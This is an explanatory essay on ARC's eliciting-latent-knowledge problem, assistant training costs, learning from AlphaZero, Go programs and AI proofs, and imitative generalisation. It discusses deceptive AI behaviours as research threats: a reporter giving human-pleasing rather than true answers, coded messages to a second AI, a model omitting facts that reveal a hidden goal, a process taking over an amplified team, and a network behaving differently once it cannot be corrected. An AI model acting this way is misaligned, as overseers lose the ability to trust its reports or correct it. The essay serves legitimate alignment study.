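The transistor effect was a specific example, but here the breaker does not have to name any knowledge that is easy for gradient descent to learn and hard for science to discover, or say how large the difference is. This makes the counterexample hard to defeat but limits what anyone can conclude from it. A developer deciding whether to use assistants would still not know how often such cases arise.

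### Reusing the assistants

ARC compared the cost of the assistants with the cost of one model, but developers can use the same assistants with many models. Suppose eleven models each cost 100 units to train and all knew the same things. The overhead would then be the assistants' 104.9 units from the example divided by 1,100, or about 0.095, which is just under a limit of 0.1.

For this to work, the models must come from separate training runs. A company may sell dozens of products built on one model, but it trained that model only once, so the products share both the benchmark's cost and the assistants' cost. Rival companies could pool their assistants if they were willing to help one another.

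People also keep what they have learned when the next model arrives. Suppose the next model costs 500 units, in line with the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for frontier language models, and has the same mix of rules and patterns at the same costs. Full transfer would cost 524.5 units, of which developers have already spent 104.9. The remaining 419.6 units are an overhead of about 0.84, down from 1.05 without reuse but still more than eight times the limit. The saving would be much larger if models stopped growing.

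The cost also depends on whether developers can reuse an assistant they have already trained. If most of the money goes to training an assistant to do research well, and running it is cheap, later rounds might add little more than running costs, such as the hourly prices Anthropic reported for its research agents. But if each new model has learned things that only a more capable assistant can work out and explain, developers will have to pay for training again.

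The overhead may also be lower than ARC's comparison implies because laboratories already train models that can do research, which are useful in themselves. If a developer would have trained these models anyway, the safety overhead should include only the extra compute needed to make them good enough at discovering and explaining what the overseen model knows. That extra compute could still be large, since customers may have little use for an explanation of a forecast that is already accurate.

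### Asking the trained model to teach

Training a second model to learn what the first has already learned seems wasteful. If the model being overseen can use language, it could serve as the assistant, and developers would pay only to train it to teach people what it has learned.

It is hard to know whether an assistant's explanations come from what it knows. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that researchers recognise some of the structures inside large language models but don't recognise many others. If models become less comprehensible as they pass human ability, they wrote, it will be increasingly unclear whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or only predicting what a person would say. In the second case, the teacher would be the human simulator from ARC's original problem. Developers might therefore need to solve that problem before they could trust the teacher.

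People could test what the model teaches them, whereas the vault's owners can only accept or reject the reporter's answer. If the model taught that a certain voltage corrupts a memory chip, an engineer could try it on the bench, and a false claim would fail the test. But such tests only check what the lessons include. If the lessons left out the transistor effect, the engineer would have nothing to test and no reason to suspect an omission. Omissions matter more here than in ordinary teaching because the vault's AI can exploit whatever the lessons leave out.

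Even an honest model may need further training before it can explain what it knows. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of a person in a room with a computer that forecasts camera footage by simulating every molecule. The person may understand that someone outside wants to know what is really happening, not just what the camera shows, but they still have to do the hard work of finding the answer in the simulation. If no training example required this work, a network might never develop the machinery for it. The essay allows that a sufficiently powerful network might work out the translation when asked, but its author expected that ability to come too late.

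ARC was more optimistic about this step. It assumed that, given the right incentive, a system clever enough to discover strange new physics could also translate it fairly easily into talk of tables and chairs, just as physicists can move between quantum mechanics and everyday descriptions. On that view, the problem is that the loss does not reward translation. If *Some thoughts on human abstractions* is right, translation itself adds to the training cost, so using the trained model as the assistant saves the cost of discovery but not the cost of explanation.

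### Narrow questions and broad knowledge

The vault's owners only want to know whether the diamond is on its pedestal and whether the camera shows what is really there, so they do not need a complete education. ARC relied on this point when it proposed the reporter. It thought that answers to even the narrowest questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very general and powerful system.

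This should make *K* smaller. Much of what a large model has learned about history or cooking, for example, is probably irrelevant to the diamond, so the assistants could leave it out.

The answer to a narrow question may depend on almost anything. Whether the diamond is still there might depend on the physics of transistors, a weakness in the camera's software, or a guard's habit of looking away at a certain time. To decide which knowledge to leave out, people would have to know which facts could matter to a plan they have not thought of. The search makes this harder because it can select any plan it finds that produces good footage, including one that relies on facts people considered irrelevant.

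Narrow questions also help a direct translator more than they help the assistants. A direct translator has to report one fact that the predictor has already computed, but the assistants have to teach the operator enough to create and label examples of every trick the reporter might otherwise miss. In the invented example, dropping half of the rules would save only 2.45 units. Leaving out patterns would make the strategy practical only if most of them turned out to be irrelevant.

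Developers could instead keep the models narrow. They might use gradient descent to learn about transistors, for example, while people kept their own understanding of rooms, thieves and diamonds. Christiano and colleagues mentioned this hope but did not pursue it, because in the worst case someone will build broad models anyway. They also saw subtle questions about how narrow a model must be to be safe and how people would combine several such models.

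### When science has the advantage

ARC did not think that gradient descent would always be cheaper than science. For example, people might understand the world in terms of solid objects and flowing liquids while an AI models it in terms of atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI has discovered that everything consists of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues thought science would have an unusually good chance of beating gradient descent in these cases, even though such deep changes in physics may sound like the hardest for people to understand, because people could trace how the new structures produce the old ones.

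The physics of gases is an example of how this can work. People knew about temperature and pressure before they knew about molecules. Once they had the molecular theory, they could derive the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules and keep using the familiar words. A few equations covered an immense number of cases, so someone who understood the equations did not need to learn each case separately.

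ARC considered such a tidy mismatch unlikely. It was far more worried about messy knowledge that has no clean relation to human concepts and perhaps no short explanation, some of which might already exist inside language models. The patterns in the invented example are of this kind. If no compact theory explains them, people can't replace many observations with one explanation, which is the main thing that makes science efficient.

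How much the assistants would cost to train therefore depends heavily on what models learn. Training them might cost little if most of a model's advantage over people comes from theories that people have not found yet, which the assistants could pass on, but it could cost an enormous amount if the advantage comes from very large numbers of small regularities. ARC's argument does not show which is more common.

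### What a developer can afford to change

One proposal sent to ARC would have made the assistants' job easier by changing the predictor. Developers would reward the predictor during training for being easy to study, so that it developed recognisable internal parts for diamonds, robbers and sensors. People could then understand what it had learned because its concepts would be similar to theirs.

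The report responds that the same counterexample applies. The concepts that produce the best forecasts may be ones that nobody understands. A predictor that had to avoid them would forecast less well, and a competitor that used them would have the better system. The report grants that this might be acceptable in practice if the loss was modest and developers agreed not to take the more dangerous approach, but its goal is a method that does not depend on such an agreement.

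They hoped the reporter would take perhaps 10% as much compute to train as the predictor. If a safety method doubled the reporter's training compute, the overhead would rise from 10% to 20%, which they did not think was too bad. Doubling the predictor's training compute would add 100%. A developer can therefore make the reporter's training much more elaborate, but has to leave the predictor's training almost unchanged.

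ARC hoped for 10% but did not derive the figure from any experiment. By comparison, full transfer in the invented example costs more than ten times as much as a reporter at that price, even though its only purpose is to provide better labels for training the reporter. If reporters were cheap, developers could also train several and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering, though ten separate reporters at 10% each would cost as much as the predictor.

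After this counterexample, much of the work on the problem concentrated on the reporter. ARC said it did not expect most ways of improving the training data to succeed, including giving people AI help or more time to think. It thought developers would probably need to look at how the reporter computed its answers and penalise the wrong ways of doing so. In early 2022 it offered prizes for new methods. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. All six groups of prize-winning proposals tried to produce an honest reporter by changing how it was trained or what it could see, and none tried to reduce the resources that science requires.

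One of these proposals imagines a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Each attempt takes the thief half as long as the one before, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames, too fast for anyone watching to notice. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

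ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so honest answers would have to change greatly too. The penalty might then favour the human simulator.

Another group of proposals would reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers contain more useful information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that a reporter could send the second AI coded messages through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Blocking simple codes would make this harder, but ARC could still imagine worlds where it worked.

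These proposals would make the reporter more expensive, which ARC's accounting allows, and people would not need to learn what the predictor knows. But ARC found counterexamples to these proposals as well, so they were not a proven alternative to the assistants.

### If compute were unlimited

Because ARC rejected the assistants for needing too much compute to train, readers asked whether it thought they would work if compute were not a constraint. ARC answered that doing science feels as though it would work with enough compute, which was why the report had to emphasise the budget. But it guessed that the strategy would probably still fail, or at least need a lot more work, and that the failures would be less obvious and the counterexamples stranger.

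Developers would still have only a limited set of training examples and no worked-out method for collecting them. A system could do well on all the examples and behave differently in other situations, no matter how much compute the assistants used.

ARC also did not know whether the enormous team that iterated amplification tries to imitate would eventually work out all of science, no matter how long it had. Guaranteeing this seemed to ARC almost as hard as solving the original problem, because the strategy partly hands the problem to people and their assistants and trusts them to find a solution.

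ARC thought that even if the team worked well, a process within it would probably start pursuing its own goals and take over. ARC was not sure how to prevent this without bringing back some form of competitiveness that would let the honest part of the team keep up with the rest.

Developers willing to give up performance have a simpler option. They can train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and use science and debate to improve people's predictions. This model would not use knowledge that people and their assistants lacked. But the reason to build a stronger model is to go beyond what they can work out, and this model could not do that.

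ARC knew of no easy way to keep that extra ability by spending more. It thought that a method whose only flaw was being very expensive would be major progress and might be most of the way to a full solution. In the worst case, it did not expect a very slow method to be much easier to find than a fast one, because most realistic kinds of slowdown can grow without limit. If ARC is right, cheaper assistants would answer the cost objection but would not by themselves make the strategy safe.

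## What science, games and mathematics show about learning from trained models

ARC's argument depends on how much compute it takes to teach people everything a model knows. Nobody had measured this when ARC made the argument, and its AlphaFold comparison was only an intuition. Since then, researchers in several fields have tried to learn from trained models, and a few have measured how much people learned. None of them set out to test ARC's claim or recorded the compute it depends on.

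### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. Because the network did not learn from human games, it may contain ideas that no human player has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

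Inside the network, each position produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, so that the weighted sum is higher when the concept is more strongly present. To find the weights *v*, they took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and a worse one that its search had rejected, and required that

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

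at each move, where *z* is the list of activations and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Among the weights that met this condition, they took those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, including ideas that players already knew and patterns that occurred in only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was useful to another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games described it better than activations from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest,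 leaving fewer than 18 in every 1,000 of the original candidates.

Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar or meaningless rather than beyond human understanding. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that another machine had already learned from examples.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, a level that few players reach. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

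| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 out of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated to that square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was useful, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved playing for space instead of winning back material, finding AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missing it in another afterwards.

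Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, and the study's puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the concepts. They did run such a comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when it trained on a concept's positions than on random ones.

That comparison also gives a rough idea of how much training is needed. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, the earlier version handled a concept's positions as well as it would have after 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. Passing on an idea may take far less training than rediscovering it, if the trained model can supply the lessons. ARC's comparison was with assistants that do the research themselves. But the student was nearly the same network as the teacher, and the 50 rounds don't include the work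 of finding the concept, so the saving for a person could be much smaller.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, the study used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice. The comparison required 58 billion game patterns that had never occurred in play.

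According to Scientific American, the quality of human Go moves stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better decisions afterwards.

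This was real competitive play over several years, so it is better evidence of lasting benefit than a few dozen puzzles. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a professional can raise the score by memorising a program's favourite opening without knowing why it works, and the memorised move will count as new if nobody has played it before. Players cannot rely on memory for a whole game, since they soon reach a position neither has studied. Still, a rise in average quality does not show how much of the program's reasoning the players learned, and professionals remain weaker than the programs.

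Habit may explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues noticed that grandmasters tend to look first for moves that fit general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero had never learned those principles as rules. Nature reports that the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman similarly compared one AI proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". When habit is the only obstacle, a few examples may be enough to overcome it, and the knowledge will be easy to pass on. ARC was more worried about knowledge that has no short description.

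### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also train a model on something people already understand and look inside it for the known theory. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a force that depends on the masses of two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r* between them:

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

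where *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next, but Newton's law also applies to a falling apple or a spacecraft.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that governs them. In their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, researchers give a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and observe how it extrapolates. Many rules fit a small dataset equally well, so the one its predictions follow is a clue to how the model represents the world. If a model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should reflect the forces between bodies.

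According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network predicted orbits very accurately but did not develop an internal representation of gravitational forces, even when it was as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and trained on 20 billion tokens. Vafa and colleagues found a related shortcut in a model trained on the board game Othello. The model tended to extrapolate based on which next moves were legal, even though two quite different boards can allow the same moves.

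If a model's success depends on many local regularities, a researcher who examines its internals will not find a compact theory to teach. In that respect, the orbit study supports ARC's worry about messy knowledge. But scientists had already found a compact law that training by gradient descent did not produce, despite plentiful data. Anyone who knows that law can predict the planets without learning whatever the network uses instead. People do not have to understand the world as the model does, as long as their understanding covers the same facts.

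The result also depends on how developers build and train the network. *From Kepler to Newton* attributes much of what such a model learns to its inductive biases, its built-in preferences among explanations that fit the data equally well. One design's failure to find a law like Newton's therefore does not show that gradient descent can never find one.

### How small the scientific models are

AlphaFold does not describe the steps by which a protein folds or provide a rule a biologist could apply by hand. It is also tiny compared with the models ARC's argument is about.

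Epoch AI divides protein models into two kinds. Protein language models learn from large collections of biological sequences, while specialised models such as AlphaFold predict particular properties. The top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the specialised ones. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* concentrates on models affected by a threshold of 10²³ operations, which a US executive order set for reporting models of this type. By contrast, the largest general models passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, Epoch AI estimates, and Grok 4 took about five times that. A protein language model exactly at the reporting threshold would therefore compare with Grok 4 as follows:

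(5 × 10²⁶) / 10²³ = 5,000

A specialised model trained with a tenth of this protein model's compute would have used 1/50,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Differences of this size make success with scientific models hard to interpret. Suppose fully explaining a specialised model trained with 10²² FLOP took a hundred times its training compute. By ARC's measure the overhead would be 100, which is hopeless. Yet the explanation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train Grok 4, which a large laboratory could easily supply. At the same ratio, explaining Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An institution could therefore explain a small model and learn almost nothing about whether it had enough compute to explain a large one, unless it also recorded the ratio of explanation compute to training compute.

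### AI proofs that mathematicians have digested

Checking a result is more clearly separate from understanding it in mathematics than in any other field. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step, and then trust the theorem without following the argument. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems, and mathematicians were open about how much of the reasoning they had understood.

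In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually including it in textbooks in its most natural form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Tao, a leading mathematician, considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI. He expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them.

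He cites a test called First Proof, in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of them, at least one system produced a solution that expert referees passed. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. At those prices, paying an expert to read a proof can easily cost more than generating it.

Tao also thinks a proof can be too smooth. In a paper written by a person, readers can tell that a step is difficult from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. An AI system may present the hard and the routine steps in the same tone, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Training assistants to write explanations that people rate as clear could make this worse.

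One AI result passed through several of these stages very quickly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size using only addition and multiplication. Suppose such a map is reversible near every point, so that small changes to the input always produce distinguishable outputs. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible as a whole. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work by Anthropic's Claude Fable. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

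- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A short calculation shows that the map is reversible near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a different proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and Lean versions appeared the same day.

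None of this explained why such a map exists. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once for it to work, which looks like a very unlikely coincidence. The next day Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a version of an explanation that others had found. It begins with school algebra. The cubic polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. So multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and the operation is not reversible as a whole.

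However, multiplication is nearly reversible close to any given pair. A small change to the two factors moves their roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from the linear factor, provided the quadratic does not share it. One also has to fix the scale, because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Multiplication then has both properties the counterexample needs. The last step is to restrict it to a slice of the possible pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

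Tao found by calculation that one type of slice works, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. The account still explains most of what had looked like a coincidence, and someone who understands it could try the same construction with polynomials of other degrees. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI helped with the understanding as well as the discovery.

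In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric problem open since 1946. Within a week, The Decoder reports, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Reusing a technique like this is a practical test of understanding, and the vault's operator has to reuse knowledge in much the same way. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.

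### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, implies that prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid. The checks also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis, without altered definitions or software loopholes (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

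Hardly anyone can explain how the proof works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not publish the written version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it is 60,000 pages long. (Alpöge first said 250,000, then said he was joking.) He said he could not have made it readable, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

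The proof may be hard to understand more because of its length than because of any alien idea. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the exhaustive search of an early chess computer. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the analysis automatically, so this is only a first impression. If it is right, people might understand any single page of the proof and still not know why the theorem holds, but they might also find a shorter proof. A mathematician who reports working on the problem for over a decade has released a separate proof of under 1,000 pages. If that proof holds up, people could understand why the theorem is true without learning how Claude reached it.

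Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts most value on the consistency and reliability of mathematics, which computer checking strengthens. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should also be something people can grasp and share. Physics World reports a related complaint from David Bessis that proofs written for Lean may lose the insight mathematicians usually gain from a proof. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Martin Hairer's advice to authors includes rewriting AI-assisted mathematics in their own words, which is hard to do without understanding it.

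If the owners of the SmartVault had an equivalent of Lean, Hales's standard would satisfy them, because they could verify that the diamond was safe and ignore the reasoning. They have no such checker, which is why ARC wanted people to understand more. The Riemann proof is also an easier case than theirs because every step is written down, whereas a predictor's knowledge of the transistor effect is spread through its parameters. Claude worked out the proof with Alpöge after its training, not during it. The proof is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to follow a strong model's reasoning than about how hard it is to extract what gradient descent has stored.

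### What people chose to learn

The Jacobian and unit distance results count most strongly against ARC's worry. In both cases, people soon took an idea from a machine's discovery that they could explain or apply elsewhere. The chess and Go studies also count against the worry, though it is less certain what the players understood. The Riemann proof supports the worry, although by early December mathematicians had had only two weeks to study it. The orbit study also supports it, to the extent that it shows an accurate model need not contain a theory that people could learn from it.

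In all these successes people learned something, but ARC's strategy requires them to learn everything that could affect the answer to their question. After their lessons, the grandmasters solved 24 of 52 new puzzles, up from 13 before. That is a large improvement for a player, but they still missed 28, even though the concepts had passed a filter for teachability. Misses like these would matter more to the vault's owners than the improvement, because a search for attractive footage would settle on whatever the owners had failed to learn.

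The people in these studies also chose what to learn, or heard about a result because it was interesting. Even if researchers picked 20 things at random from everything a model had learned, and people managed to learn all 20, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with people being unable to learn roughly 14% of the rest, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the researchers picked the 20 things for being promising, the result would set no limit on the share that people couldn't learn.

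The people learning from the models were also unusually well prepared. Schut and colleagues relied on grandmasters to infer a concept from a few positions, which is possible because people have studied chess for centuries. A general model may have learned regularities in a subject that has no comparable experts. Chess, Go and mathematics also provide ways to check what someone has learned, either by comparison with a stronger program or by checking a proof. An engineer who drew the wrong lesson from a general model about an unfamiliar weakness in a camera might have no such way to discover the mistake.

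AlphaZero's training also gave it no incentive to mislead people. It was rewarded for winning games against itself, and it chose the same moves whether or not people would later study them. A general model pursuing a hidden goal could leave out whatever would expose that goal. An experiment like the one with the grandmasters would not detect the omission, because the puzzles would cover only the concepts the pupils were taught, and their scores on those would still rise.

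## Using gradient descent to search for knowledge people can use

If gradient descent can learn things that assistants doing science lack the resources to discover, people might use it to improve their own understanding. A computer would search through possible additions to what people know and keep whichever one helped them predict the camera footage best. Because people would make better predictions with notes describing the transistor effect than without them, the search would produce those notes, and nobody would have to discover the effect by experiment.

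Christiano and colleagues called this imitative generalisation, and considered it even more speculative than training honest assistants. Christiano first proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, renamed it in 2021.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) with an example about dog breeds. Some contractors know what dogs are but cannot tell breeds apart, and there are no books on the subject, only a set of labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network trained on these photos might learn that a husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a husky is a picture with a lot of white in it. Both rules fit the photos, but only the first would work for a husky on grass.

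People who had never heard of huskies would still think the word more likely to mean a kind of dog than a kind of background. This judgement, made before looking at the data, is called a prior. Imitative generalisation chooses between rules using the human prior instead of whatever prior the network has.

Let *z* be a set of notes on how to label the photos, *x* a photo and *y* its label. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

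log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes before seeing any labels. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability people give to the correct label when they look at the photo and assume the notes are true. The Σ adds the logarithms of P(*y* | *x*, *z*) over all the labelled photos.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives this from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the notes once someone has seen the whole dataset *D*:

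P(*z* | *D*) = P(*D* | *z*) × P(*z*) / P(*D*)

P(*D*) is the same for all notes, so it does not affect which are best. If the photos are independent, P(*D* | *z*) is the product of the probabilities for the individual photos, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best notes are therefore the ones people would believe most if they could study all the data. People don't need to study it all, because they judge only one photo at a time.

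### Two sets of notes and ten photos

Suppose there are ten labelled photos, five of huskies on snow and five of other dogs on grass. One set of notes describes a husky as a fluffy, wolf-like dog, and the other says that a husky is any dog photographed on snow. People give the dog notes a prior probability of 0.1 and the snow notes 0.001. Snow is easier to see than a resemblance to a wolf, so people using the snow notes give each correct label a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for people using the dog notes. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

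| Notes | Plausibility | Fit to ten photos | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fluffy, wolf-like dog | −2.3 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| Dog on snow | −6.9 | −0.5 | −7.4 |

The search selects the dog notes even though they fit the photos slightly worse. Shown a new photo of a husky on grass, people using the dog notes give "husky" a probability of 0.9, whereas people using the snow notes would give it 0.05.

But the prior is counted only once, while every photo adds to the fit. With 86 photos of the same kind, the snow notes would score higher overall. A single husky on grass among the labelled photos would cancel the advantage the snow notes gain from about 53 of the others. The human prior can therefore determine which notes are chosen when two sets predict almost equally well, but in a dataset of millions it cannot outweigh even slightly worse average predictions.

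### How the search runs

People cannot judge every photo under every set of notes that the search considers, so models learn to imitate their judgements. The procedure is a loop, followed by a final step:

1. Developers show people candidate notes and ask how plausible they are. They also ask people how likely various labels are if the notes are true. People may find it easier to compare two options than to give a number.
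2. Developers train one imitator to predict the judgements of plausibility and another to predict the judgements about labels.
3. An optimiser changes the notes to raise the total score, using the imitators' predictions in place of people.
4. People judge some of the changed notes, and developers retrain the imitators so that they stay accurate as the search moves on.
5. When the score stops improving, people use the final notes to label a random sample of new photos. A network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest.

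People generalise from snow to grass with the help of the notes. The final network learns from a random sample of the same photos it has to label, so it never encounters an unfamiliar kind of photo. This makes its answers reliable on average, but it can still fail in rare cases. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out, a network might learn to keep track of the date, or detect that its developers can no longer change it, and then behave differently.

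If developers rewarded a model for both correct predictions and a convincing explanation, the explanation could have nothing to do with how the model made the predictions. In imitative generalisation, by contrast, notes that sound convincing but don't help people predict will score badly.

In the SmartVault case, *x* is the footage so far and a list of actions, and *y* is the footage that follows. The camera supplies every *y*, so nobody has to label anything during the search. Notes that explain the transistor effect would improve people's predictions of what the camera shows once its memory is corrupted. The operator could then use the notes to stage and label thefts, just as they could with knowledge from the assistants.

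### Lessons that nobody can argue for

Barnes and Christiano had come to this idea partly because of a weakness in debate. On AXRP, Barnes imagined two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by tracking energy or by tracking forces. One has tried many problems and found that energy works better. There is no logical argument for this, so the judge would have to go through all those problems to check it. The judge would have to repeat the check in every later debate that depended on the same experience.

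Imitative generalisation goes through the data once and puts what it learns in the notes. A debater can then cite the line on when to use energy, and the judge can accept it because it has already proved useful for prediction. This would let people use knowledge that comes from long experience, which debaters with limited computing power often cannot justify step by step.

The notes would need to be enormous to contain everything a large network learns from its data. Barnes thought that writing out what AlphaFold knows as text would be horribly inefficient, and that people would have no idea what the text meant. Christiano had suggested notes the size of a library, which people would consult through debaters or through another model that produced any passage on request. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares using such notes to answering questions after a few hours with Wikipedia. A reader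 needs only the relevant pages, so using a library to make one prediction seems feasible.

### Judging a library

It seems much harder to judge how plausible a whole library is. P(*z*) is the probability that everything in the notes is true. If the library contains 1,000 unrelated statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the statements all express the same fact, the probability is 0.99. A person who reads a few pages can estimate the chance that each statement is true but may not know how the statements depend on one another.

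In *Learning the Smooth Prior*, Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022) saw this as an obstacle to the method. Irving imagined a model that could turn one sentence into another through a long series of small changes, for example from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves to one about ripe tomatoes being red. The first and last sentences are unrelated, but neighbouring ones mean nearly the same thing, so there is no natural place to divide the series into separate facts. An earlier experiment with a language model had produced similar series, although some of them passed through both a sentence and its opposite.

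The probability of the whole library can't, in general, be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a four-sided die, and two fair coins provide another. The statements "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match" each have a probability of one half, and any two are both true with probability one quarter. All three are also true with probability one quarter. If "the coins match" is replaced with "the coins differ", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can't be true together. In a debate about the library, a dishonest debater could cite the probabilities of pairs as evidence that the whole library was plausible.

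Irving still hoped that some version of the calculation would work in most cases, if researchers could identify the patterns of dependence that break it and stop debaters from exploiting them. In a reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he described two ways the approach might be safe. Either probabilities calculated from small groups are accurate enough to keep the remaining error within safety margins, or something like eliciting latent knowledge works and developers can restrict the model to acting on what people can interpret. In the second case, imitative generalisation would depend on a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC hoped it would help to solve.

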